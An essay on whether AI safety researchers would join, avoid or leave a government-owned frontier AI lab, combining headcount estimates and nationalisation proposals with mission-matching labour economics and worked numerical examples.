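# Mission-motivated staff and the sorting of AI safety researchers between public and private labs

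## The question, and where safety researchers work now

A frontier lab is an organisation that builds the most capable AI models. Private companies own all the frontier labs in the United States and Britain. Since 2024 a congressional commission, several researchers and a growing number of commentators have proposed or predicted a frontier lab that a government owns or directs. Such a state lab would need computing power, money and safety researchers, whose main work is to make advanced AI systems reliable, controllable or well understood, or to measure their dangers. Whether these researchers would join it, avoid it or leave it is partly a question about AI policy and partly an old question in labour economics about how people choose between employers when they care about more than salary.

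Suppose a researcher tests models for deception. She builds situations in which a model could gain something by misleading its user, and records what the model does. She has two job offers. A private frontier lab would let her work on models before their release and would pay her partly in shares. A government institute, a public body that tests or studies AI models but does not build frontier ones, would give her a civil servant's salary and some influence on policy. A state lab would be a public employer with frontier models of its own. It might also require a security clearance, which is a government's formal permission to see classified information, granted after a background investigation.

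A researcher's outside option is the best job she gives up by taking the one she chooses. If she accepts lower pay than she could earn elsewhere because she cares about the result, she is giving donated labour. An organisation's mission is what it pursues, and how, in so far as staff value it apart from pay. Economists call the employer who sets the terms the principal, and the worker, whose effort the principal cannot fully observe, the agent. A researcher is a motivated agent if she gains something besides money when a mission she shares succeeds. She has a mission match with an employer that pursues the mission she values. When many people make such job choices, different kinds of workers end up with different employers, which is called sorting.

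Public ownership could affect her choice in two ways. A private lab's shareholders are its residual claimants, meaning they keep whatever remains after the lab has paid its costs, and she may suspect that her unpaid overtime enriches them. She may also have public service motivation, a wish to serve the public through her work, which economists treat as a reason to work harder than pay alone would lead her to. Neither consideration is decisive, because a company's mission may match hers better if the state lab's mission is to beat a rival country to a weapon.

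### How many there are, and who employs them

Some technical safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. Others study what happens inside a model as it computes, train models to follow human intentions, or design controls that would hold even if a model tried to get round them. A second group, nearly as large, works on policy and governance.

The most detailed public count dates from September 2025. It gives 68 active organisations with about 620 full-time equivalents in technical work, and 45 organisations with about 490 in non-technical work, or some 1,100 people in all. The same compiler had estimated 300 and 100 for 2022. The method was simple: search for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, visit their websites, and estimate the staff of each. For teams inside large companies, the compiler read research agendas and publications and judged how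 many full-time people they implied. Grouping the technical entries by type of employer gives roughly this picture:

| Employer | Technical safety staff, September 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 90 | 15% |
| Smaller companies | 75 | 12% |
| Governments | 50 | 8% |
| Universities | 130 | 21% |
| Nonprofits | 275 | 44% |

Britain's AI Security Institute accounts for nearly all of the government row, with 50 technical staff and another 25 in policy. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, appears only among the non-technical organisations, with 10 staff.

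The frontier-lab row is the least reliable. It lists 15 people at OpenAI, while a newer tally from March 2026 puts OpenAI's safety staff at around 200. That tally finds 373 safety staff across the leading AI companies, or 3.4% of their workforce. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, called it a "rough estimate". It doesn't define "safety", so it may mix alignment researchers with people who moderate content or write policy. It also averages over very different firms, since reports put xAI's safety team at two or three people. Replacing the 90 in the table with 373 would raise the frontier labs' share of the field from about a seventh to about two fifths. The true share is probably in between. The difference matters a lot to a government hoping to hire, because if the low figure is right, most of the field already works outside the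 big companies, often at nonprofits that cannot match company pay, whereas if the high figure is right, the largest single group works for the employers that are hardest to outbid.

The list has other errors that make its counts too low in some places and too high in others. It gives one university centre 10 technical staff, though a member of the centre put the number at about 18, and it omits several Chinese groups. It also counts everyone at some policy centres, although only a fraction of them study advanced AI.

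New entrants are plentiful. Research fellowships expect to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, several times the size of the whole technical field in the 2025 count. Employers lack experienced people, above all those who can run a project alone and supervise juniors. A new state lab could fill its junior posts quickly, but it would have to compete with every other employer for the same few hundred people able to direct junior staff.

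### What people have proposed

The idea became prominent in 2024, first as a forecast. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of mental work. He expected the labs to merge more or less voluntarily rather than be literally nationalised, and thought their relationship with the Pentagon might resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He also expected a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, under extreme vetting and constant monitoring and with "reduced freedom to leave".

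In November of that year, a similar proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body whose mandate is to report to Congress on the national security implications of economic relations with China (USCC, *2024 Executive Summary*, 2024). Its annual report asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, noted that this was the first of 32 recommendations. The commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific plan for the investment, and it was still far too early to know how such a programme would recruit.

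Other authors considered how to design a central project. Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies, which would start with a pilot and gradually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Belfield argued that a joint project could be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than one run by a single company or state. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, took no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development and asked how to make it less dangerous if it did. Hastings-Woodhouse also discussed the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive control the distribution of scarce materials and compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. If the government used the Act to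 take up most of the necessary computing power, nobody outside the project could train a frontier model, and a researcher who wanted to work on frontier models would have no option outside it. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this.

In 2026 the debate turned to ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies. In June, President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). A minority stake would make the public one shareholder among several, but the same managers would set the same terms for staff, so it would not by itself create a state lab.

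Two proposals from later in the year go further. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (who is unconnected to the senator's plan) propose running the companies' research like a national laboratory and their data centres like a public utility. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls for nationalization without waiting for a crash. After readers mistook the column for a call to bail out the owners, Ackerman reissued it as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), which proposes using the Defense Production Act to take over the companies without compensating their owners.

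Opponents have raised several objections. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer argued that outright ownership and equity stakes both replace competition with political choice, and he preferred broad taxes and general regulation. Mike Masnick called the Republican version hypocritical in *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (Techdirt, 2026). In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), Rebecca Gibbons argued that the comparison with nuclear weapons is leading AI policy astray.

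The American government has so far built no public lab for frontier AI. Its Genesis Mission spends over $5 billion on 278 projects that use AI to speed up science, not to build frontier models (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The president's Super Intelligence Force had four named leaders by October but no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Switzerland, Spain and Singapore run public AI labs, as Schneier and Sanders point out, but none of these competes at the frontier.

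### Why it matters who does the work

Staffing would matter less if a lab could define good safety work and then check the result. A lab can do this for some tasks. For example, anyone can rerun a fixed list of harmful requests and count how many the model refuses.

Suppose a researcher spends three months testing a model for deception and reports that she found none. Her employer cannot tell from the report whether the model is honest or her tests were weak, unless someone equally skilled repeats the work. Bonuses do not help much, because a bonus for clean results rewards shallow testing and a bonus for alarming ones rewards false alarms. The employer ends up relying on her own desire to find out whether the model is deceptive.

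Hastings-Woodhouse gives reasons to think that much of the work at a central project would be like this. Scientists disagree about how hard it is to align advanced AI (make it behave as its developers intend), and methods for evaluating models are new. Among the companies' published safety frameworks in 2025, only xAI's named the tests it would use, and it did not set the scores that would trigger a response. Technical staff would be the first to see a new danger, so the analysis recommends rules on what they must report, a protected channel for dissent and a way to call an emergency halt. All three depend on someone noticing something odd and being willing to make trouble about it. *Situational Awareness* describes a moment when that would matter: the safety measurements are ambiguous, a three-month delay might clarify them, and intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the model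 and is racing ahead.

Audits could partly replace caring staff. The same analysis recommends an internal audit function and a risk team separate from the people who manage the risks, both of which would make the lab less dependent on any one researcher's goodwill. But auditing safety research is also hard to check, so some of the problem would move to the auditors. Relying on staff who care has limits too. They can still lose the argument with a minister or a board, and they may care about something other than safety. Someone who joins a state lab to help her country build advanced AI first is also motivated by a mission, and a lab full of such people might work hard but do little safety testing.

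### Who applies, who can take the job, who stays

Discussion of a state lab tends to run these three questions together under the heading of "talent". They have different answers.

Researchers decide where to apply based on money, the mission, interesting models, and colleagues they respect, but they can take a job only if they meet its requirements, such as citizenship, clearance, and sometimes a particular degree or a home near the capital. A large number of applicants is therefore weak evidence that a lab can fill its positions. Many AI safety fellowships, for example, accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and several of these still admit fewer people than they have room for.

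Whether researchers stay depends on what happens after they sign the contract, and for some proposals retention is the first question. A government that founds a new lab has to recruit its staff, while one that nationalises Anthropic inherits them and finds out over the following months who leaves. Schneier and Sanders, who are unusually direct about this, would tie pay to the civil service, and staff who dislike it "can go elsewhere", if any private lab can still afford them. That condition matters because their plan starts from a crash that would have worsened everyone's outside options. During a boom, the same pay rule could cause all the staff to leave.

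Low turnover also does not always mean that staff are committed. In the project that Aschenbrenner foresaw, security rules would restrict departures, so keeping all its staff for two years would not show that any of them still believed in the mission.

Concern about safety also doesn't determine whether a researcher stays at a private lab or leaves. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #81* that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the fear that AI could cause human extinction. According to Ackerman, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the same company, responded by putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger kept working there. A researcher with that fear can leave to avoid helping build dangerous AI, or stay because a replacement might care less about safety.

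## The economic model of matching workers to missions

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) sets out the standard economic model of staff who care about a mission. Besley and Ghatak had in mind schools, hospitals, charities and government departments, where workers want the work to succeed and the employer cannot watch how hard they try. The same is true of a lab that hires safety researchers.

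### One employer and one researcher

In the model, one employer hires one worker, here a safety researcher, for a project that either succeeds or fails. Success is worth π to the employer and θ to the researcher, on top of her pay. If the project tests whether an AI system deceives its users, for example, θ is the monetary value she puts on getting the answer right.

Her effort, e, is the probability that the project succeeds, so an effort of 0.45 means a 45% chance. Effort costs her e²/2, which makes each extra bit harder than the last. The employer cannot see e, but it can see whether the project succeeded, so it offers her a fixed wage w and a bonus b for success. Her expected gain is

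e(b + θ) + w − e²/2.

The marginal benefit of her effort is b + θ and its marginal disutility is e, so she chooses e = b + θ. Raising either the bonus, b, or how much she cares, θ, by 0.1 raises her effort by 0.1, but the employer pays only for the bonus.

The employer's expected gain is e(π − b) − w. The fixed wage has no effect on effort, so the employer sets it at the minimum the worker needs to live on. A higher bonus increases effort but leaves the employer less of the reward. If the worker were rich, she could buy the project outright and keep everything it earned, and she would choose e = π + θ, the effort that makes their joint gain largest. Besley and Ghatak rule this out by assuming that she has no wealth. The employer could still get that much effort by setting the bonus at π, but it would keep none of the reward.

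The best bonus depends on her outside option and on which of them cares more about success:

- If her outside option is poor and she values success at least as much as the employer does, the bonus is zero. She works for the mission alone and e = θ.
- If her outside option is poor and the employer values success more, the bonus is (π − θ)/2 and effort is (π + θ)/2.
- If her outside option is good, the employer has to match it. When the other job is worth ū to her, effort is √(2(ū − w)) and the bonus is that amount minus θ.

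The second formula comes from substituting e = b + θ into the employer's gain, which gives (π − b)(b + θ) − w. This is largest when b is halfway between π and −θ. The third formula comes from the worker's gain, which is e²/2 + w under any contract. Setting this equal to ū determines her effort, and the bonus is that effort minus her motivation, θ.

In this example, the minimum wage is zero and success is worth 0.6 to the employer. Success is worth 0.3 to a researcher who shares the employer's mission and 0.1 to one who doesn't. In the last two rows, a rival profit-seeking lab offers either researcher a job worth 0.32.

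| Outside option | Researcher | Bonus | Effort | Employer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Matched | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.2025 |
| Poor | Mismatched | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.1225 |
| Rival offers 0.32 | Matched | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Rival offers 0.32 | Mismatched | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.08 |

When outside options are poor, a matched researcher works harder for a smaller bonus than a mismatched one. Across many organisations, those that pay the largest bonuses therefore get the least effort. This is because employers use larger bonuses to motivate staff who do not share their mission, not because bonuses reduce effort. Besley and Ghatak think this helps to explain why for-profit hospitals rely more on performance bonuses for their managers than nonprofit hospitals do.

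To compete with the rival's offer, the matched employer must raise its bonus to 0.5. It then keeps 0.1 from each success, or 0.08 on average once failures are counted. The mismatched employer would have to pay the worker 0.7 for a success worth 0.6, so it cannot hire her. The most an employer can offer as a bonus is the full value of a success. That would make the job worth 0.405 to her at the matched employer and 0.245 at the mismatched one, and the rival's offer, worth 0.32, falls between the two.

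The rival is also the richer employer. To make that offer, a lab with no mission must value success at 0.8 and pay her all of it as a bonus. She would then choose an effort of 0.8 and gain 0.8²/2, or 0.32. The matched employer, with only 0.6 to spend, gets the same effort for a bonus of 0.5. The difference of 0.3 between the two bonuses is her donated labour, which equals θ.

A crash in the AI industry would reverse this movement, which matters for Schneier and Sanders's plan to nationalise the companies after a crash. If no rival were bidding for a researcher, the employer whose mission she shares could cut her bonus from 0.5 to 0.15 and still keep her, but her effort would fall from 0.8 to 0.45. In the model, a government that hires after a crash therefore pays its researchers less but also gets less work from each of them.

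### Why like pairs with like

Besley and Ghatak next model many employers and workers choosing one another. They call a set of pairings stable if no employer and worker who aren't already paired could sign a contract that leaves both strictly better off. They prove that in every stable set of pairings, employers with a mission hire workers who share it, and profit-seeking employers hire workers who care only about money.

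Suppose a safety-minded lab has hired a researcher whose mission is national advantage, while a lab that pursues national advantage has hired a safety researcher. The researchers' outside options are poor, so both pairs settle on a bonus of 0.25 and an effort of 0.35. Each lab has an expected payoff of 0.1225, and each researcher gains about 0.06. The safety lab can then offer the safety researcher a bonus of 0.15. The bonus is smaller, but she cares more about success there, so her effort rises to 0.45 and her gain to about 0.10. The safety lab's expected payoff rises to 0.2025. Both prefer the new contract, so the old pairings break up.

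The general proof compares the cost of hiring each worker when the safety researcher is at the other lab and that lab's natural recruit is at the safety lab. At equal cost, the safety lab would prefer the safety researcher, so if it doesn't hire her, she must cost more than the worker it has. By the same reasoning, if the other lab doesn't hire its natural recruit, that person must cost more than the safety researcher. Each would have to cost more than the other, which is impossible.

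This argument assumes that every worker is equally able, that nobody spends time searching, and that each mission has exactly as many employers as workers. Real labs hire people by the hundred, and the number of posts at safety-minded labs may not equal the number of safety researchers who want one. If there are too few posts, some of these researchers will have to leave the field or work at labs whose mission they do not share.

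### How much a match is worth

It is hard to learn from ordinary workplaces whether matching workers to missions raises effort, because people choose their jobs. Carpenter and Gong (2013), in *Motivating Agents*, avoided this problem by assigning people to employers at random. Weeks before the 2012 American presidential election, they surveyed students on their politics. They then had each student stuff and address letters to independent voters in Ohio for either the Obama or the Romney campaign. Some students received only a fixed wage, and others also got 50 cents or a dollar for each letter.

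Students who worked for the candidate they favored produced 72% more than students who worked for the opposing candidate. Compared with people who cared little about either candidate, matched students produced about a quarter more and mismatched students 43% less, so most of the gap came from bad matches lowering output. Paying per letter raised output by 86% among mismatched students but by only 13% among matched students, as expected if money and mission are substitutes.

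Cassar (2019), *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives*, reports results less favourable to the theory. A socially useful mission let employers spend less on pay, but workers whose mission matched their preferences tried no harder than workers with a random one, even when all the subjects came from a pool selected for motivation. This result is compatible with that of the campaign experiment if people mind working for a cause they oppose much more than they mind working for their second-favourite good cause. Some workers in the campaign experiment opposed their mission, which may not happen when all the missions are good causes.

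If that is right, a state lab should worry most about appearing hostile to what safety researchers want. Besley and Ghatak rule this out by assuming that θ is never negative, but their model is easy to extend. Suppose a researcher thinks it would be slightly bad if a race to build advanced AI succeeded, and values success at −0.1. With a poor outside option, she needs a bonus of 0.35 and supplies an effort of only 0.25. Against the rival's offer of 0.32, she would need a bonus of 0.9, which is 1.5 times what success is worth to the employer.

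Setting up a safety team and leaving it alone may not be enough for a state lab to satisfy such people. *What drives motivated agents* (Koppel and Regner, 2019) reports an experiment that separated the effort people make for the right mission from the effort they make for a principal who has chosen that mission. Subjects responded mostly to whether the principal shared their mission. This suggests that a researcher would do less for a director who tolerates safety work than for one who believes in it.

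None of these experiments involved a career, a research field or a government secret. Letters are also easy to count, so payment by the letter could recover more than two thirds of the output lost to a bad match. A test for deception is much harder to score. Ghatak (2026), in *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents*, adapts the model to this case by assuming that the employer sees a signal of success that is right with probability q. Effort becomes b(2q − 1) + θ. If the signal is right three times out of four, each unit of bonus has half its former effect. If it is right only half the time, the bonus has no effect and effort equals θ. Success in safety research is often nearly that hard to measure, so a state lab with the wrong mission could not count on bonuses to restore the lost effort.

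### Compromise missions

An employer that cannot find a researcher who shares its mission can move that mission closer to the one preferred by the researcher it hires. Besley and Ghatak place missions on a line from 0 to 1, and in their example one end is secular schooling and the other is strongly religious schooling. For AI labs, 0 could stand for safety however much it slows development, and 1 for building the most capable system before a rival country does.

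Let the researcher's ideal be 0.2 and the employer's 0.8. As before, success at their own ideals is worth 0.3 to her and 0.6 to the employer. For each, that value falls by half the square of the distance from their ideal.

If the employer insists on a mission of 0.8, which is 0.6 away from the researcher's ideal, the value of success to her falls by 0.18 to 0.12. The employer pays a bonus of 0.24 and gets an effort of 0.36. At a mission of 0.5, the value of success is 0.045 below its maximum for each side, which leaves 0.255 for her and 0.555 for the employer. The bonus falls to 0.15 and effort rises to 0.405. If the researcher's ideal had been 0.8, the employer would have paid the same bonus of 0.15 and got an effort of 0.45.

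The compromise also benefits the employer, even though it likes the new mission less. When the outside option is poor, the employer's expected gain is (π + θ)²/4, so it should choose the mission that maximizes the sum of the two values. That mission is the midpoint when both sides' losses grow at the same rate. In this example, the compromise raises the employer's gain from 0.130 to 0.164, compared with 0.2025 under a true match. Compromising on the mission can therefore be worthwhile for a government on productivity grounds alone.

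This depends on the researcher believing the promise. If the employer can choose the mission after hiring her, it will choose 0.8, and a researcher who foresees this will supply an effort of 0.36 from the start. Besley and Ghatak suggest that nonprofit status, or a board of trustees that guards the mission, can make a promise credible. A government has particular difficulty making such a promise credible, because an election can replace the minister who made it. Ghatak's lecture still lists credible commitment to a mission as an open question.

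The midpoint result depends on the simple set-up. Cassar (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Endogenous Project Mission*, analysed an employer that does not know how motivated its workers are. The employer still moves the mission towards the worker's ideal because it cannot contract on effort, but not knowing her motivation leads it to shift the mission back towards its own ideal.

### One mission or several

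Several proposals for a state lab would merge the existing labs or absorb them over time. Besley and Ghatak's result on uniform missions counts against this, as far as motivation goes. In their school example, the government might impose a single mission midway between what two groups of heads and teachers want. It then makes no difference which teacher works for which head, because the mission is the same everywhere. If each school instead chooses its own mission and recruits teachers who share it, motivation is higher in every school than under the single mission.

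If one group of researchers has an ideal mission of 0.2 and the other 0.8, a shared mission of 0.5 leaves everyone 0.3 from their ideal, and effort is 0.405. Effort would be 0.45 if each group worked at a separate lab with its ideal mission. This gain of about 11% is modest, but it comes with no increase in bonuses.

The difference grows when a rival bids for staff. Against the offer of 0.32, a lab with a distinct mission and matched staff keeps 0.08. A lab with the uniform mission has to pay a bonus of 0.545 for a success worth 0.555, so it keeps 0.008 and would lose all its staff if the rival offered slightly more. The rival's offer fixes effort at 0.8 under either system, so the loss from a uniform mission comes entirely from the cost of keeping staff.

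A merged project could escape this by removing the rival, for instance if the government used the Defense Production Act to take most of the computing power. Researchers set on frontier work would then have a poor outside option, so the project could keep their pay low. They would supply 0.405, about half of what they would supply if a rival were bidding for them.

Conditional government funding has a similar effect on private labs. Besley and Ghatak treat a government that funds a private organisation as a donor. If it requires a change of mission in return, the staff lose some motivation, and the managers may too. Their example was federal support for faith-based programmes in the United States, which some conservatives feared would demoralise the churches that accepted it. If a lab and its researchers both have an ideal mission of 0.2 and a defence contract requires 0.5, effort drops from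 0.45 to 0.405, as it did under the uniform mission. The contract may still be worth taking, because the model doesn't include the benefits of what the lab buys with the money.

Besley and Ghatak (2003), in *Incentives, Choice, and Accountability in the Provision of Public Services*, give three conditions under which they expect the case for several missions to hold: there are several legitimate missions that people care about, effort that nobody monitors matters a great deal, and users of the service can tell what they are choosing between. Teaching meets these conditions, unlike issuing passports. Safety research clearly meets the condition on effort. People disagree about whether the different labs' missions are all legitimate. Safety research meets the condition on users least well, since few people outside a lab can judge how safe its models are.

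There are also reasons to merge labs that are unrelated to motivation. Belfield argued that a joint project would be more legitimate and more secure, and those benefits could justify a 10% loss of effort. A government can learn from the result on uniform missions that merging would reduce effort, and who would bear the loss.

### Where state ownership comes in

Besley and Ghatak deliberately leave ownership out of the model, so nothing so far depends on who owns the lab. They point out that a government that owns a car plant has the same organisational problems as Ford or General Motors. A private company can also have a mission, as in their example of the Body Shop, which refused to test cosmetics on animals. In 2003 they wrote that debates on public services gave ownership "far too much weight".

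A safety researcher judges a state lab by its mission, pay and working conditions. If the lab has the mission she wants, it is the matched employer in the table. If it exists to beat a rival country, it is probably the mismatched one, and she may prefer a private lab. If it is a commercial venture with a state shareholder, she will treat it like any other company.

The model has no separate term for working conditions, but one is easy to add. Suppose the state lab imposes vetting and restrictions that the researcher would pay 0.05 to avoid. To match a rival offer of 0.32, the lab must now give her a job worth 0.37 before the restrictions. Even with a perfect mission match, the bonus rises from 0.5 to 0.56 and the lab's expected gain falls from 0.08 to about 0.03. If she would pay more than 0.085 to avoid the restrictions, the lab could not hire her, even if she fully agreed with its aims.

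Besley and Ghatak have a separate theory of ownership, which concerns investment and bargaining. Suppose a government values a project at 14 if a contractor invests heavily in it, and at 10 otherwise. The contractor values the project at 1 if it invests and 0 if it doesn't, and investing costs it 2. No contract can specify the investment, so the two bargain afterwards and split the gains from agreeing equally. If the government owns the project and dismisses the contractor, a fifth of the value is lost because the contractor takes its know-how away. This gives the contractor bargaining power. It expects 2.3 from the deal, which is more than the investment costs, so it invests. If the contractor owns the project, the government gets the full benefit even without a deal, because the project serves the public either way. The government therefore has little reason to pay, and the contractor doesn't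 invest because it expects only 1.

In this theory, the party that values the result most should be the owner. That would favour state ownership of a lab if the government cared more about safe AI than the investors did, and private or nonprofit ownership if it cared less.

### When the private rival has a safety mission too

In the example so far, the rival lab offers only money. A researcher there gains nothing from success beyond her bonus, so a state lab whose mission she shares can keep her with a smaller budget. The state lab keeps her until success is worth 0.9 to the rival, 50% more than the 0.6 it is worth to the state lab.

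If the rival also has a safety mission that the researcher believes in, and she values its success at 0.3 as well, the state lab loses its advantage. The state lab can still offer her a job worth at most 0.405, by paying the whole 0.6 as a bonus. A rival that values success at 0.65 can offer up to 0.45, so it wins, as would any rival that values success at more than 0.6. When the missions are equal, the researcher goes to whichever lab is willing to spend more, and that will often not be a government lab bound by civil-service pay scales.

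The state lab's position is worse if its mission leans towards national advantage and she values its success at only 0.1. Its best offer, a bonus of 0.6, is then worth 0.245 to her. The private lab can match that value with a bonus of 0.4. She would take a job that pays a third less per success, and the private lab, rather than the state lab, would receive donated labour.

Competition between two safety-minded labs for one researcher would be good for her and perhaps for everyone else. If both labs value success at 0.6, they bid the bonus up to 0.6, so neither keeps any of that value. Her effort rises to 0.9, the level that maximises the joint gain. Besley and Ghatak rule out this bidding by assuming equal numbers of employers and workers for each mission. The shortage of experienced safety researchers suggests that real labs are closer to the bidding war.

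Private labs also choose their missions, and a new competitor may change that choice. Barigozzi, Canta and Cremer (2025), in *Workers' Motivation and Quality of Services in Mission-Driven Sectors*, model two organisations that first choose whether to be ordinary for-profit firms or mission-oriented ones, then compete for staff and customers. A mission raises unit costs and attracts more motivated workers. Depending on the circumstances, both firms, only one or neither adopts a mission. A plan for a state lab is therefore risky if it assumes that rivals' missions will stay the same. A company that starts to lose researchers to the state might strengthen its commitment to safety to win them back, or it might leave that mission to the state and compete on pay.

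### Limits of the model

The model assumes that employers can observe each worker's ability and motivation. In practice, applicants know these better than any employer does. Barigozzi and Burani (2019) analyse this case in *Competition for talent when firms' mission matters*. Researchers have the same trouble judging employers, since a lab that cares little about safety can still claim to care a lot.

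The model also assumes that a worker's motivation, θ, stays fixed whatever her employer does. Ghatak's lecture describes later work with Besley and Xu that drops this assumption. In that work, new recruits start out selfish, and some become motivated through contact with motivated colleagues. The workforce drifts towards a state in which either everyone is motivated or nobody is. Committing to a mission is worthwhile only if the share of motivated staff starts above a threshold. On this view, a state lab's first hires matter a great deal. A government that took over a lab with a strong safety culture would start above the threshold, provided that its motivated staff stayed.

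Another difficulty arises with people who worry about catastrophe, because the model assumes that a researcher gains θ only when her own employer's project succeeds. Besley and Ghatak (2003) distinguish workers who want to contribute personally from workers who only want the good to be provided, no matter who provides it. A safety researcher of the second kind might join a lab whose mission she dislikes because nobody else there would run the tests. She would count as mismatched in the model, which would predict little effort from her and could be quite wrong.

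Productivity in the model means the probability that the employer's project succeeds, whatever the project is. Besley and Ghatak admit that missions can have ideological, religious or political sources and may do society no good. In the model, a lab that races towards a dangerous system with staff who all believe in the race would get the most effort and need the smallest bonuses. Sorting would also have removed the people most likely to object, so hardly anyone there would want to use the dissent channel and emergency halt that Hastings-Woodhouse recommended.

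## Whether public ownership itself draws extra effort from staff

In Besley and Ghatak's matching model, a state lab gains nothing from being public. Francois (2000), in *'Public service motivation' as an argument for government provision*, argued instead that when staff care about a service, a government bureaucracy can, under some conditions, get more effort from them than a profit-maximising firm would. This is because the two employers would respond differently if somebody slacked.

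### An owner who would finish the job

If a researcher at a private lab neglects her work on a test for deception in models, the lab may lose sales, so its owner moves engineers from another project to finish the test. If she cares only that somebody finishes it, her own effort changes little, and the lab has to pay her more to make effort worthwhile. In a bureaucracy with no residual claimant (someone who keeps the surplus), nobody gains enough to step in. She knows that any work she neglects there will stay undone, so she will do it for less pay.

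Ghatak and Mueller (2010), in *Thanks for nothing?*, turned this argument into a simple model, with nonprofits in place of governments. A worker either shirks or does the job, which takes effort as unpleasant to her as losing 100. Her manager can see which she does but couldn't prove it in court, so she gets a fixed wage and the only punishment is dismissal. Dismissal deters her only if the job is worth keeping, so an employer might have to pay 150 to a worker who doesn't care about the result.

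Now suppose she does care and values success at 60. Success also brings in a profit of 140, and the manager values success at 40 apart from the money. If she shirks, the manager can rescue the project for 160.

A manager who owns the firm gains 180 from success and therefore pays to rescue the project if the worker shirks. The worker still enjoys this success, and if she is dismissed she misses only later ones. Because she cares about the result, she will work for 90 instead of 150. If a rule lets the manager keep only 120 of the profit, success is worth 160 to the manager, which is too little to justify the rescue. The worker would then lose the current success too if she shirked, so she will work for 60.

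In general, suppose effort costs 1, an indifferent worker needs a wage of A, and a caring worker values success at θ. The caring worker's wage is then A − θ under an owner and A(1 − θ) without one, so having no owner saves (A − 1)θ, or 30 in this example. These formulas assume that she enjoys success only while she works there. If she would enjoy it just as much while working elsewhere, both wages rise by 60 and the saving is still 30.

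The saving disappears easily. Ownership would make no difference if profit were below 120, because even an owner would not pay for the rescue. It would also make no difference if the manager valued success at more than 160 for its own sake, because the rescue would then happen without any profit. Replacements also have to be slow to arrive, because if the manager could hire an equally keen worker at once for the same wage, nobody would believe that the gap would stay open. Francois's 2000 model also assumes that workers are all alike and that their pay more than covers their effort, so finding someone willing to take the job is not a problem.

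A lot of safety research does not meet the condition on profit. A private owner would pay to finish a test that reassures customers, but may see little commercial value in a test for a subtle form of deception that no customer would notice. If the researcher neglects that second test, a private lab will probably leave it undone too. The argument for public ownership is therefore stronger for safety work that companies already have a reason to do than for work they neglect.

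### Who gets the saving

Francois treats the lower wage as an advantage of public provision. Ghatak and Mueller ask who gets the savings. The worker in the example does the same work in the nonprofit as under an owner, but her gain falls from 50 to 20, counting her wage, her pleasure in success and the cost of her effort. The manager's gain rises from 90 to 100, because giving up 20 of profit saves 30 in wages.

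A manager may therefore choose the nonprofit form because staff who care about the mission then cost less to employ. In this example, the manager gains from that choice when the worker values success at 40 or more. Workers in the model never prefer the nonprofit form. The worker who gives most to the mission in effect hands part of her pay to the manager. This is a much less flattering account of nonprofits than Francois's.

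The manager can do this only while motivated workers are plentiful. If there are fewer of them than employers, some private firm is paying 150 to someone who doesn't care about the mission. A motivated worker on 60 can offer to do that job for slightly less than 150, and the firm will hire her. Ghatak and Mueller prove that nonprofits cannot survive this competition as long as for-profit firms are viable. They note that American nonprofits grew by over 5% between 2002 and 2004 while total employment fell slightly. This is consistent with the model, though other explanations are possible.

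On this reasoning, a state lab could underpay junior researchers who care about safety, since they are plentiful, but it would lose the scarce senior researchers to private labs if it underpaid them too.

When the owner doesn't step in after a failure, safety also suffers. In the basic model, a worker who tries always succeeds. Ghatak and Mueller then let projects fail despite honest effort, which makes an owner who steps in useful. If each attempt succeeds 80% of the time and the owner always makes a second one after a failure, the project succeeds 96% of the time, compared with 80% without the owner. A state lab that motivated its researchers by refusing to back them up would lose this second defence against dangerous models, which seems a poor trade for lower wages.

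Public service motivation does not always justify flat pay. *Power of incentives with motivated agents in public organizations* (Mougeot and Naegelen, 2010) models a public employee who privately knows how costly each case is, like a doctor who knows how ill a patient is. The best contract can give strong rewards for cutting costs even when the employee cares about the patients. A state lab could face the same problem if only its researchers knew how hard each model was to test.

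### Who applies when others could do the job

The discussion so far has covered workers who have already taken the job. In *Making a Difference*, Francois looked at the decision to apply. Someone who cares only about the outcome would rather another person took the job and its low pay. Similarly, most academics hope a colleague will become department head, until somebody seems likely to take the post for the wrong reasons.

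In the model, one employer has one post, and the pay doesn't cover the effort. Candidates differ in how much they value the work, and nobody can see how much anyone else does. In one version, the employer can check the work perfectly and pays only for work done. Any successful candidate then does the job equally well, so the only danger is that nobody applies. A candidate applies if

(1 + m) × p × V ≥ cost of effort − pay,

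where V is what she gains if the post is filled rather than empty, p is the chance that nobody else applies, and m is the number of other applicants she expects. The more rivals she expects, the less likely she is to get the job and have to make the sacrifice. But more rivals also make it less likely that the post needs her, and this effect is the stronger one.

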